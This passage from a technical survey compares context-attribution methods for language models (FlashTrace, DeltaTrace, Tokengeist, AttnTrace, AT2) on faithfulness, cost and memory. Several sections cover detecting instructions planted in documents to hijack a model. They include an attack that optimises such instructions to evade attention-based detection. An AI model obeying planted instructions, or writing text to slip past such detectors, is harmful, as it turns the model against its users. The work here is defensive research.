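The abstract reports average gains of up to 40 per cent in faithfulness, but that figure comes from a different measure, attribution coverage. Attribution coverage counts how many of the sentences needed for a maths problem receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. It tests plausibility and assumes that the model relied on all those sentences about equally.

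### Relevance propagation and FlashTrace

AttnLRP, a 2024 version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, is one of the main baselines in newer work. Relevance propagation starts with the logit of the output token and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the relevance in each layer must add up to the original logit. If a unit adds inputs of 6 and 4, for example, they receive 60 and 40 per cent of its relevance. An activation function passes all its relevance to its single input. AttnLRP supplies rules for parts of a transformer that don't simply add their inputs, such as the softmax and the normalisation layers.

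In practice this takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the technique to forecasting, writes the result as

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

where $z$ is the output, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\widetilde{\nabla}_x$ is a gradient computed with altered local rules. It is input-times-gradient with a different gradient, and it too ends at the embeddings of the reasoning tokens.

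FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, continues past them. It measures how much a source's contribution $z$ matters to a vector $y$ inside the model by how much shorter $y$ would be without it:

$$\text{Prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1 \big)$$

For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, -1)$, removing $z$ leaves $(1, 2)$, so the length falls from 4 to 3 and the score is 1. FlashTrace adds the vectors of all the target tokens before it computes this score, so it can score a whole span at once. It normalises the scores in each layer and combines them across layers.

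To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. It attributes the answer to everything before it, then attributes the reasoning tokens in turn, each weighted by the score it has just received. The final score for the input is

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

where $w^{(k)}$ holds the input's scores from hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of attribution that fell on the reasoning in that hop. With the shares in the example, $\rho_0$ is 0.90 and the notice again gets 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77. Pan and colleagues used one extra hop in their main experiments, so an influence that passed through two reasoning steps in succession is lost unless it also had a shorter route.

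On Qwen3-8B, FlashTrace had a lower RISE than AttnLRP on MoreHopQA (0.128 against 0.286) and on competition maths problems (0.348 against 0.368). Information Flow Routes, the method FlashTrace builds on, had the next-lowest scores (0.146 and 0.354). In a variable-tracking task, FlashTrace ranked 70 per cent of the tokens in the relevant assignments in its top tenth, compared with 21 per cent for AttnLRP.

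The hops explain little of this advantage on MoreHopQA. RISE was 0.127 and MAS was 0.209 without any extra hop, 0.128 and 0.205 with one, and 0.133 and 0.209 with three. These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness. Most of the gain over Information Flow Routes must come from treating the answer as a single span. Tracing every reasoning token separately did somewhat better, with a RISE of 0.116, which suggests that adding the vectors loses some detail.

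Pan and colleagues also report that their score fails to single out any token when many each contribute a little, and that it sometimes gives formatting or connecting words more credit than their meaning warrants. They acknowledge that the score measures how much of a source's representation reaches the target rather than the source's causal effect.

VTRACE, a similar method for models that reason about images, combines direct and indirect paths. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), it had a lower deletion RISE than FlashTrace on MMStar, a set of visual questions (0.303 against 0.325), and on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams (0.144 against 0.154). On a set of visual puzzles, attention rollout, a simpler method, did better than both in a test that restores the highest-scoring parts instead of deleting them. It scored 0.622, against 0.617 for VTRACE and 0.550 for FlashTrace.

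### DeltaTrace

A log-probability can also be divided among the context tokens without following paths through the reasoning. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original context and once with every context token replaced by the end-of-sequence token. The difference in log-probability is

$$\Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y)$$

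where $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ the masked one and $y$ the response. The target is normally the whole response, reasoning included. If the council notice made the reasoning step more likely, that effect is already part of $\Delta F$. The reasoning tokens are the same in both runs, so they take no share of the credit.

The method then works backwards through the network. An ordinary gradient uses the slope at the real input, whereas DeltaTrace uses the secant slope, which is the change in a unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input:

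$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ is saturated at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is zero. If $x$ is 0 in the masked run and 2 in the real run, the secant slope between those points is 1/2. Multiplying that slope by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the full change in output, which is 1.

Attention needs another rule because the weights $P$ and the value vectors $V$ both change between the runs. The change in their product is

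$$\Delta(PV) = P_0\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, V_0 + \Delta P\, \Delta V$$

The last term is an interaction between the two factors, and DeltaTrace gives half of it to each. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 2, so the product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The change in value accounts for 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of the increase, the change in weight for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the interaction for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. After the split, DeltaTrace attributes 0.4 of the increase to the value and 0.6 to the weight.

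At the input, each token's score is the dot product of its final slopes and the change in its embedding. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to $\Delta F$. Integrated gradients have the same property but need many points along a path. In both cases, the total is measured but how it is divided among tokens depends on a convention, so splitting the interaction differently would give other scores with the same sum.

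Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. On Qwen3-8B, it had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. These are some of the results:

| Task | RISE, AttnLRP | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve numbers for 2 keys | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
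| Retrieve numbers for 4 keys | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| Retrieve numbers for 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 |
| Retrieve 8 numbers for one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Competition maths | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.155 |

FlashTrace had the lower RISE on all three tasks that ask for several keys, and its lead grew with the number of keys, but DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence on these tasks. With two keys, the tenth of tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained 67 per cent of the evidence, compared with 46 per cent for FlashTrace. Finding the sentences that contain the answers is evidently different from finding the tokens whose removal hurts the response most.

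The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace unusually well. The test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses and scores the same full response, so it measures the decline in the quantity that DeltaTrace divides. Pan and colleagues' baselines, including AttnLRP, attributed only the final answer's tokens, although the test also scored the reasoning.

AttnLRP's poor results at finding evidence also depend on the set-up. On a variable-tracking task, Pan and colleagues reported 21 per cent for AttnLRP and 70 per cent for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues used the same examples and the same 10 per cent budget but ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, and got 83 per cent for AttnLRP and 72 per cent for FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found every supporting fact in 87.5 per cent of examples, compared with 85.4 per cent for DeltaTrace and 75.0 per cent for FlashTrace.

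### Conversations and tool calls

When an assistant uses tools, there can be more steps between a source and an answer. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution points to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier message in which the agent had combined the customer's health reason for cancelling with an insurance record, which it had found using an ID the customer gave near the start.

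Tokengeist traces such chains backwards with any base attribution method:

1. Score all earlier turns for their influence on the target and keep the top three.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If the model wrote the turn, make it the new target and repeat.
4. If the turn is a tool's result, go to the message in which the model called the tool, and continue from there.

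Step 4 follows a fixed link instead of an attribution score because the model didn't write the tool's result. The search goes back at most eight links. At each turn, it ends by keeping only links that score at least 85 per cent as high as the strongest.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, each with a reference graph of the turns behind it. They measured how well the predicted links matched the graph (edge F1) and how many of the original sources the search reached (source recall). With averaged attention as the base method, the averages over four models were:

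| | Attention applied once | With the fixed tool link | Full Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Edge F1, TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
| Source recall, ConFETTI | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall, TauBench | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |

The fixed link accounts for more than half of the improvement in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench, whose chains are longer. Nearly all of the improvement in source recall on TauBench comes from the recursion. The number of links between a source and the target affects recall separately from distance. Among ConFETTI sources at least ten turns back, a single round of attention found 32 per cent of those one link from the target and 6 per cent of those four or more links away. Tokengeist found over 90 per cent of both groups.

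These results are stronger evidence of where information came from than of what influenced the model's output. GPT models produced the reference graphs, and humans checked samples and disputed cases. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but the attention weights came from smaller open models. A base method that only compares the meanings of texts, without using a model's internals, still reached 76.5 per cent source recall on TauBench when Tokengeist applied it recursively.

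Tang and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant's turns, so that each model's attention was used to attribute text that model had written. Recursion still helped, raising Llama's edge F1 on TauBench from 32.1 to 58.7. But they could score only the statements whose whole chain survived the rewriting, which for Llama was 398 of 3,099.

Tracing can also locate the origin of a mistake. In one conversation, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel, but the agent cancelled both. The reference graph for the agent's report leads back to the first request, which influenced the agent, but omits the correction that the agent should have followed.

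### What the model would have written instead

CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace all explain a response that already exists, and the deletion tests keep its wording fixed. If a passage had been missing from the start, the model might have reasoned differently and might have given a different answer.

Scoring fixed reasoning text can exaggerate a passage's importance to the answer. Removing the council notice lowered the log-probability of the step and the answer by 3.97, mainly because the model is very unlikely to write "4 May" without it. If the model wrote new reasoning without the notice, it might infer from the walker's blog that the bridge reopened in May and still give the same answer.

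Attribution can also understate a passage's influence. Suppose that at the start of its reasoning the model chooses between two approaches that lead to different answers, and that a passage raises the probability of the approach it took from 0.45 to 0.55. Removing the passage lowers the log-probability of that choice by only 0.20 and may not change the log-probability of the text that follows. But without the passage, a model that always takes the likelier approach would give the other answer. If the model samples at random, the answer changes in about one case in ten.

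Detecting either error requires removing the passage and having the model write again, as in the experiments in *Did the Model Use That?*. Tokengeist's rewritten conversations don't provide this test because the original sources stayed in place. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues describe a comparable calculation for an agent's actions but don't test it. The agent continues after each possible action, and the calculation averages the difference in outcome.

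The right measurement depends on what the user wants to know. Tracing where a sentence in the reasoning came from requires the recorded text, since a new run may not contain that sentence. To learn whether a document changed a decision, the user needs enough new runs to separate the document's effect from the variation between samples.

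## What each method costs on a long context

The alternatives to ablation differ more than a hundredfold in the compute they need, and some need more than the ablations they are meant to replace.

### Counting in forward passes

One forward pass over the whole context and answer is a convenient unit of running time. A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, but it can take longer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 GPU, AT2 was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass, so the backward pass took roughly as long as four forward passes.

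The table applies both figures to an answer with 15 context-sensitive tokens, meaning tokens that MIRAGE's first step selects.

| Method | Computation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| AT2, after training | recompute the attention weights | under 0.5 |
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3–5 |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 reverse | 4–6 |
| AttnTrace | 30 forward, each on 40% of the passages | about 12 |
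| ContextCite | 32 forward | 32 |
| MIRAGE | 2 forward, 15 backward | 32–62 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward | 60–100 |

Qi and colleagues give MIRAGE's total computation as $2F + nB$, where $F$ is a forward pass, $B$ a backward pass and $n$ the number of context-sensitive tokens. The total is equivalent to 8 to 14 forward passes with three such tokens, but at least as much as 32 ablations with 15, so MIRAGE saves computation only on answers with few context-sensitive tokens. Qi and colleagues note that a gradient-free score in the second step would remove the backward passes.

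The figure for integrated gradients assumes a single score for the whole answer. Scoring the 15 tokens separately takes 15 backward passes at each step, the equivalent of 620 to 1,220 forward passes in total. The figure for ContextCite is too high because the method deletes half the sources on average, so its 32 runs process about as much text as 16 full ones.

AT2's low figure assumes that the model's internal vectors are still in memory after it has written the answer. If they aren't, AT2 needs another forward pass to recompute them. Training AT2 also takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as 2,000 attributions with 32 ablations each. AT2 therefore saves computation once a service has attributed more than 2,000 answers with the same model, or about 250 if the alternative is 256 ablations per answer. The break-even point is lower for long documents, because AT2's general training set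 contains only prompts of up to 10,000 characters, which take less time to process. A new model needs new coefficients, so the training has to be repeated unless someone has already published them.

### Measured times

Wang and colleagues report the time per answer for AttnTrace and its competitors, using Llama-3.1-8B on 80 GB A100s. They planted either instructions in documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words or false information among 50 retrieved passages. Precision is the share of each method's five top-ranked passages that were planted. Each range covers three datasets.

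| Method | Seconds, long documents | Precision | Seconds, 50 passages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 1.9–3.3 | 72–81% | 0.7–0.8 | 75–87% |
| AT2 | 2.5–4.0 | 86–95% | 1.1–1.7 | 60–66% |
| Each passage alone | 4.0–5.4 | 94–98% | 1.8–2.1 | 74–87% |
| Gradient norm | 6.6–10.8 | 5–8% | 1.1–1.7 | 11–33% |
| AttnTrace | 19–44 | 96–99% | 5.8–8.5 | 89–96% |
| Leave-one-out | 182–464 | 17–21% | 19–33 | 24–34% |
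| TracLLM | 359–645 | 94–98% | 96–144 | 78–89% |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 362–648 | 72–90% | 102–180 | 74–83% |

For the tests with 50 passages, Wang and colleagues report about 10 seconds for AttnTrace and more than 100 for TracLLM, an ablation method from the same research group. On long documents both methods took several times longer, but AttnTrace was still about 15 to 19 times faster. It took 36 seconds to find the hidden instruction in an 18,350-word research paper.

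The comparison with ContextCite is less informative because its 500 ablations were chosen to roughly match TracLLM's running time. If time rises in proportion to the number of ablations, 32 ablations would take about 23 to 41 seconds on the long documents and 7 to 11 seconds on the 50 passages, which is close to AttnTrace's times. Precision would probably be lower than with 500. The times for the ablation and gradient methods are identical to those in the earlier TracLLM paper, so Wang and colleagues probably reused them.

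AT2 was faster than AttnTrace on every dataset, but on the 50 passages it was less precise than a plain average. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the model's attention was spread over several planted passages and the most useful heads differ between tasks.

### Faster forms of ablation

Attention and gradients should also be compared with ablation methods that need less computation than testing every source. *AttriBoT* combines three ways to speed up leave-one-out: reusing stored computation, scoring large units before small ones, and running the ablations on a smaller model. As an invented example, suppose a context has 50 documents of ten sentences each. Testing every sentence takes 500 runs. Testing the documents first and then only the sentences in the best three takes 80. On a model a tenth of the size, those 80 runs need about as much computation as 8 runs of the original,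 and reusing stored computation might halve that. Leave-one-out would then need computation in the same range as a single gradient.

Each shortcut can introduce errors. A smaller model may rely on different passages than the original model. Testing whole documents first can miss a sentence that appears in two of them.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a group search to find the $K$ most influential passages. It divides the context into more than $K$ groups, scores each group by ablation, keeps the best $K$, splits them in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, it starts with 8 groups of 25 and then scores at most 10 groups in each of five further rounds. This takes at most 58 group scores, compared with 200 scores if each passage is scored individually.

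The group search saves the most time when each score takes a lot of computation, as Shapley values do. Estimating them requires adding the passages in many random orders and measuring the effect of each addition. With $e$ orders and $n$ passages, the number of model runs is proportional to $en$ for ordinary Shapley estimation and to $Ke\log n$ for the group search. On the longest documents, Shapley estimation with 20 orders took 4,280 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took 645 seconds and was slightly more precise. In a test with 40,000 words of synthetic text, Shapley estimation took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

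A much simpler form of ablation may be the stronger competitor. It gives the model each passage alone and measures the probability of the original answer. This takes one run per passage, but the runs are short, and together they process little more text than one run over the full context. On long documents it took 4 to 5 seconds and was about as precise as TracLLM.

Testing each passage alone fails when an answer depends on a combination of passages. In one experiment with GPT-4o-mini, one planted passage gave Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to output it. Testing passages alone found 14 per cent of the planted text, compared with 95 per cent for TracLLM. In a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98 per cent of the planted instructions, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

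### Memory

Long contexts can exhaust a processor's memory before running time becomes a problem. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each attention head computes a matrix of 100 million weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so storing every matrix at two bytes per weight would take about 205 GB, more than two 80 GB processors can hold.

Most current software avoids this with FlashAttention, a 2022 method that calculates attention in small blocks. It uses each block of weights to update the output, then reuses the space for the next block, so the full matrix never exists in memory. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. FlashAttention also leaves no saved attention weights to use for attribution after the model has finished.

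An attribution method needs only the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the context, and it can recompute them. For an answer of 100 tokens, these weights take up about 2 GB in the same example. AT2 recomputes them from the model's internal vectors and takes less than half the time of a forward pass, including this step.

A backward pass needs values from the forward pass to compute the gradient at each layer, so the software must either store them or recompute them. Storing just one vector per token at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 2.6 GB for 10,000 tokens, and the intermediate values inside the layers take several times as much. Recomputing one layer at a time saves most of this memory but adds roughly one more forward pass of computation.

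DeltaTrace recomputes values in this way and also handles attention in blocks, so its extra memory grows only linearly with the length of the text. Liang and colleagues compared it with FlashTrace on 16 examples using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2, less than a second per example for both. Peak memory was 18.8 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace. The model's weights would take up about 16 GB in each case at two bytes per parameter, so DeltaTrace needed roughly half as much additional memory.

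Other methods keep the values despite the memory this takes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the direction that raises the target token's logit and passes it back through a simplified, linear version of each layer, which takes one forward and one backward pass. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the method took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B on a 40 GB A100. Activation patching, which runs the model again for each component it tests, took 5,371 seconds. Peak memory was similar, at 17.5 GB and 15.6 GB respectively. But SQuAD's paragraphs are short, and Jantsch and colleagues warn that storing the values takes a lot of memory on very long contexts.

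The paper's accuracy results also show that more computation doesn't guarantee a better score. One test replaced the embeddings of high-scoring tokens with zeros, and another kept only those tokens. On a measure combining the two effects, the paper's method scored 74.8 on SQuAD, compared with 72.4 for averaged attention and 61.6 for integrated gradients.

### Layers without attention weights

Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid of this kind. Its linear layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which stores what it has read in a matrix of fixed size. In simplified form, each token updates the matrix and reads from it as follows:

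$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $\alpha_t$ controls how much earlier memory the layer keeps, $k_t$ and $u_t$ determine what it writes, and $q_t$ determines what it reads out as $o_t$. When the model generates its answer, everything the layer has retained from the context is mixed together in $S_t$. The layer has no weight from an answer token to a particular context token.

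In a model that replaces some attention layers with linear layers, averaged attention, AttnTrace and AT2 could use only the remaining attention layers. They would miss information that reached the answer through the linear layers, and AT2 would have fewer features to learn from. Ablation needs no changes, and its runs take less computation because linear layers are more efficient on long texts. Gradients can also pass through the linear layers' memory updates.

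DeltaTrace includes a rule for dividing a change in $o_t$ among the values written, the gates and the earlier memory. Liang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-9B with the 13 tasks they had used for Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 tasks and a lower MAS on 12. On HotpotQA, it found every supporting fact in 95.8 per cent of examples, compared with 58.3 per cent for FlashTrace. They did not test averaged attention or learned head coefficients, so the loss from ignoring the linear layers remains unmeasured.

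### Closed models and stand-ins

Attention and gradient methods need access to a model's weights, so they can't be used directly on closed models such as GPT-5. Ablation needs only the probability of the original answer, but some services don't provide that either. TracLLM can instead have the closed model write a new answer for each ablation and measure how many word sequences the new answer shares with the original. The test with Bob's favourite phrase used this version. Writing a new answer takes longer than scoring an existing one, and a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in substance.

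The usual workaround is to use an open model to attribute the closed model's answer. AttnTrace did this with Llama-3.1-8B and found at least 87 per cent of the passages containing hidden instructions for every closed model tested, including models from Google and Anthropic. Removing the five highest-scoring passages reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60 per cent to zero, so the passages Llama identified had influenced GPT-5 as well.

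However, planted instructions are an easy case. Qi and colleagues doubt that the workaround is valid in general, because the open model might never have generated the answer being attributed. They do suggest investigating whether a smaller model could substitute for a larger one.

Knowledge stored in a model's weights is a likely source of error. Suppose a closed model learned in training that the Aldmoor footbridge reopened in May 2019, but the open stand-in did not. The stand-in would depend on the council notice for the date, so the notice would get a high score even if the closed model would have written the same date without it. Removing the notice and asking the closed model again several times would expose the error.

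## Whether agreement with ablation makes attention an explanation

Most of the comparisons so far treat ablation as the truth, and AT2 came close to it without running any ablations on the answer in question. Its success supports an argument that attention can show what influenced an answer:

1. A source influenced a statement to the extent that removing the source makes the model less likely to write the statement.
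2. AT2's weighted combination of attention heads predicts the effects of removal on examples outside its training data.
3. A score that predicts an effect on new examples carries information about that effect.
4. Attention weights, combined in this way, therefore carry faithful information about influence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition of influence and limit their conclusion accordingly. They write that attention can attribute a model's behaviour faithfully, "at least with respect to representing the effects of ablating sources".

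Agreement with ablation shows that attention scores carry information about a passage's influence, which is a weaker claim than that attention explains the answer. If a program that scored passages only by how many words they share with the answer could predict the effects of removing them, its scores would carry that information too, but nobody would call them an account of how the model works. AT2's published tests compare it with averaged attention, gradients and surrogate models, but not with text matching, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy depends on attention. A defender of attention as an explanation could reply that text matching should fail when the answer misstates a passage or when a passage resembles the answer but did not influence it.

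### Which of the 2019 claims it answers

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed poorly with other measures of importance, including leave-one-out. AT2 shows that attention can agree with ablation in the language models it was tested on. The earlier result still holds for the single set of raw weights it concerned, and a raw average over heads still works badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The individual heads contained information about importance, but extracting it took 64,000 ablations.

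Agreement with ablation doesn't show that an attention-based explanation is unique, because very different attention weights can still accompany the same prediction. AT2's coefficients have a similar ambiguity. If two heads always attended to the same passages, coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 would give every source the same score. This does little harm to attribution, since users need only the scores, but it means a large coefficient doesn't identify a head the model depends on.

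Whoever trains a model can make its attention misleading, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their adversaries. AT2 has some protection against this because it learns its coefficients from context ablations run on the same model. If the attention were no longer informative, AT2 would predict new ablations badly, which a routine test would reveal.

Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who can change the text but not the model. They added a prefix or suffix to a planted instruction and optimised it to make Llama-3.1-8B give the attacker's answer while drawing as little attention as possible. To help the attacker, they based the attribution on the tenth layer alone. The optimised instructions succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, and in all of those AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first. The attention on the planted text was hard to reduce below about three times the upper end of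 the usual range for clean passages. This suggests that separating attention from influence is harder when the attacker has to write a text than when researchers can set the weights directly, though one optimiser's failure on one model doesn't prove that evasion is impossible.

The causal role of individual weights is the largest gap. AT2's ablations stop every head from attending to a source. Information moves between positions in a transformer only through attention, so these ablations necessarily hide the source, whichever heads normally carry the information. Finding those heads requires changing them separately. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) estimates the effects of such changes from gradients. The estimates correlated with the results of modifying heads directly and took less than 4 per cent of the computation.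 Across four translation models, some heads improved performance when they attended to several different kinds of relation between words. The models also seemed to contain heads with overlapping functions, so changing one head may have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

### Training and testing with the same kind of removal

AT2 was trained and tested on ablations that mask attention, so good results might partly reflect peculiarities of masking. Masking leaves the remaining words at their original positions, whereas deleting text, as ContextCite does, moves later words up to fill the gap. AT2's coefficients might predict the effects of deletion less well.

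The best reply is an experiment in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved answers by using AT2 to shorten the context. It goes beyond AT2's training, which involved neither deleting whole passages nor checking whether answers were correct. But keeping a relevant passage can improve an answer even if the model overlooked that passage the first time, so the experiment tests whether AT2 finds useful passages more than whether it finds the ones that influenced the original answer.

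### Planted instructions and planted facts

Wang and colleagues used AT2 with its default settings to search for planted text, which is a harder test of whether AT2's coefficients generalise. The table gives the precision and recall, in per cent, of each method's top five passages. Recall is the share of all planted passages that a method found.

| Dataset | Planted text | Averaged attention | AT2 | AttnTrace | Leave-one-out |
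|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | instruction | 77 / 63 | 87 / 71 | 99 / 81 | 17 / 13 |
| NarrativeQA | instruction | 72 / 64 | 86 / 76 | 96 / 85 | 21 / 18 |
| QMSum | instruction | 81 / 64 | 95 / 74 | 99 / 78 | 19 / 15 |
| Natural Questions | false facts | 87 / 87 | 66 / 66 | 96 / 96 | 24 / 24 |
| HotpotQA | false facts | 75 / 75 | 66 / 66 | 95 / 95 | 27 / 27 |
| MS MARCO | false facts | 84 / 85 | 60 / 61 | 89 / 89 | 34 / 34 |

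Recall could not reach 100 per cent in the first three rows because there were usually more than five planted segments to find. The researchers inserted each instruction five times, and when a copy straddled two segments, both counted as planted.

AT2's precision was 10 to 14 points higher than averaged attention's for instructions, but 9 to 24 points lower for false facts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the most useful heads differ between tasks, which would also fit the finding that Kang and colleagues' coefficients were less accurate on unfamiliar image tasks.

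Defenders can point out that general coefficients worked about as well as task-specific ones in AT2's own tests, which included questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Unfamiliar questions therefore probably did not cause the losses on those datasets. A more plausible cause is that five passages repeated the same false claim.

Passage length may also have contributed. The segments of the long documents had 100 words each, while retrieved passages vary in length. AT2 sums the attention within a passage, which favours long passages, whereas the averaged-attention baseline divides by length. If the planted passages were shorter than the genuine ones, AT2 would have been at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to its coefficients.

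The scoring also assumes that all five planted passages contributed to the answer. If the model had relied on only two, a method that identified those two and three genuine passages would have had a precision of 40 per cent, even though it had found both planted passages the model used. Leave-one-out's very low scores show that this standard differs greatly from measuring the effect of removing one passage.

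### How much text a deletion test keeps

Deletion tests can also favor methods that give higher scores on average, even if they rank words badly. Huang and Chan found this in a test that keeps each word with probability equal to its score $s_i$, which is between 0 and 1. The test replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros and measures how close the model's predictions stay to the originals. When a method gives higher scores, the test keeps more words, and the method's result improves.

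On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved 0.132 on this test, where higher is better. Gradient saliency kept 21 words and achieved 0.087, and last-layer attention kept 17 and achieved 0.052. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores. It kept 62 words and achieved 0.138.

Their correction replaces each score $s_i$ with $s_i^\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

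$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The order stays the same, but the expected number of words kept falls from 1.5 to 1.07. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combined the results. With equal amounts of text, random scores came last on average for both models they tested.

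Even so, most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. In the companion test, which removes high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still did slightly better than last-layer attention on one model (0.779 against 0.768). Huang and Chan also acknowledge that input with zeroed embeddings may differ from any natural text.

The measures used for AT2 are less exposed to this problem. The top-k drop removes the same number of sources for every method. But sentences differ in length, so a method that prefers long ones removes more text. This difference is unlikely to fully explain AT2's advantage over averaged attention, because AT2 also did better when every source was a single token.

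The LDS is more vulnerable because random ablations keep different numbers of sources. This variation probably inflated the LDS of random scores in Kang and colleagues' image tests. It raises the LDS of averaged attention too, so AT2's lead over averaged attention must have another cause, but the absolute values may be too high. Using only ablations that keep the same number of sources would remove the effect.

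### Several copies of the same fact

Redundant passages are a problem for defining influence as the effect of removal, because removing the copy that the model used may change nothing if another copy remains. Randl and colleagues concede that their Shapley-style scores assume documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for one query tend to repeat each other.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often facts are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. One survey report gives the highest share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than in past elections, 92 per cent, in two charts and two passages of text. A dataset of questions about such documents marks only one of these four places as the evidence. For 19.5 per cent of 154 test questions from this dataset, the document contained at least one other exact copy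 of a required fact. An AI model identified the copies, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some.

Yuan and colleagues took questions with copies where a model had answered correctly. They masked either the marked evidence or every copy they had found. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Questions | Marked evidence masked | All known copies masked |
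|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

The samples are small, but the effect is large for every model. When a fact appeared in only one place, between 11 and 33 per cent of answers survived masking that place. Testing whether an answer depended on a fact therefore requires masking every copy of it, because masking one copy shows only whether the answer depended on that copy.

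Defenders of ablation can reply that this is only a fault of leave-one-out, since random ablations sometimes remove all the copies together. That is true for two copies, but the signal fades quickly as the number grows. Suppose the footbridge context contains $m$ copies of the council notice, and the answer's logit is 1.386 if at least one copy remains and −1.386 if none does. Each copy stays with probability one half, as in ContextCite. Removing a particular copy matters only when the other $m - 1$ have gone too, so without the LASSO penalty its expected coefficient is

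$$w = 2.773 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{m-1}$$

A single notice scores 2.773, two copies score 1.386 each, and five copies score 0.173 each. The walker's blog made a difference of 0.288. If that difference stays the same when there are five copies, the blog outranks every copy of the sentence the answer depends on.

Attention falls less sharply. In the earlier example with five copies, head A's weight on each notice fell only to a third, and each notice still ranked above the blog, so agreeing less with ablation would be an advantage here.

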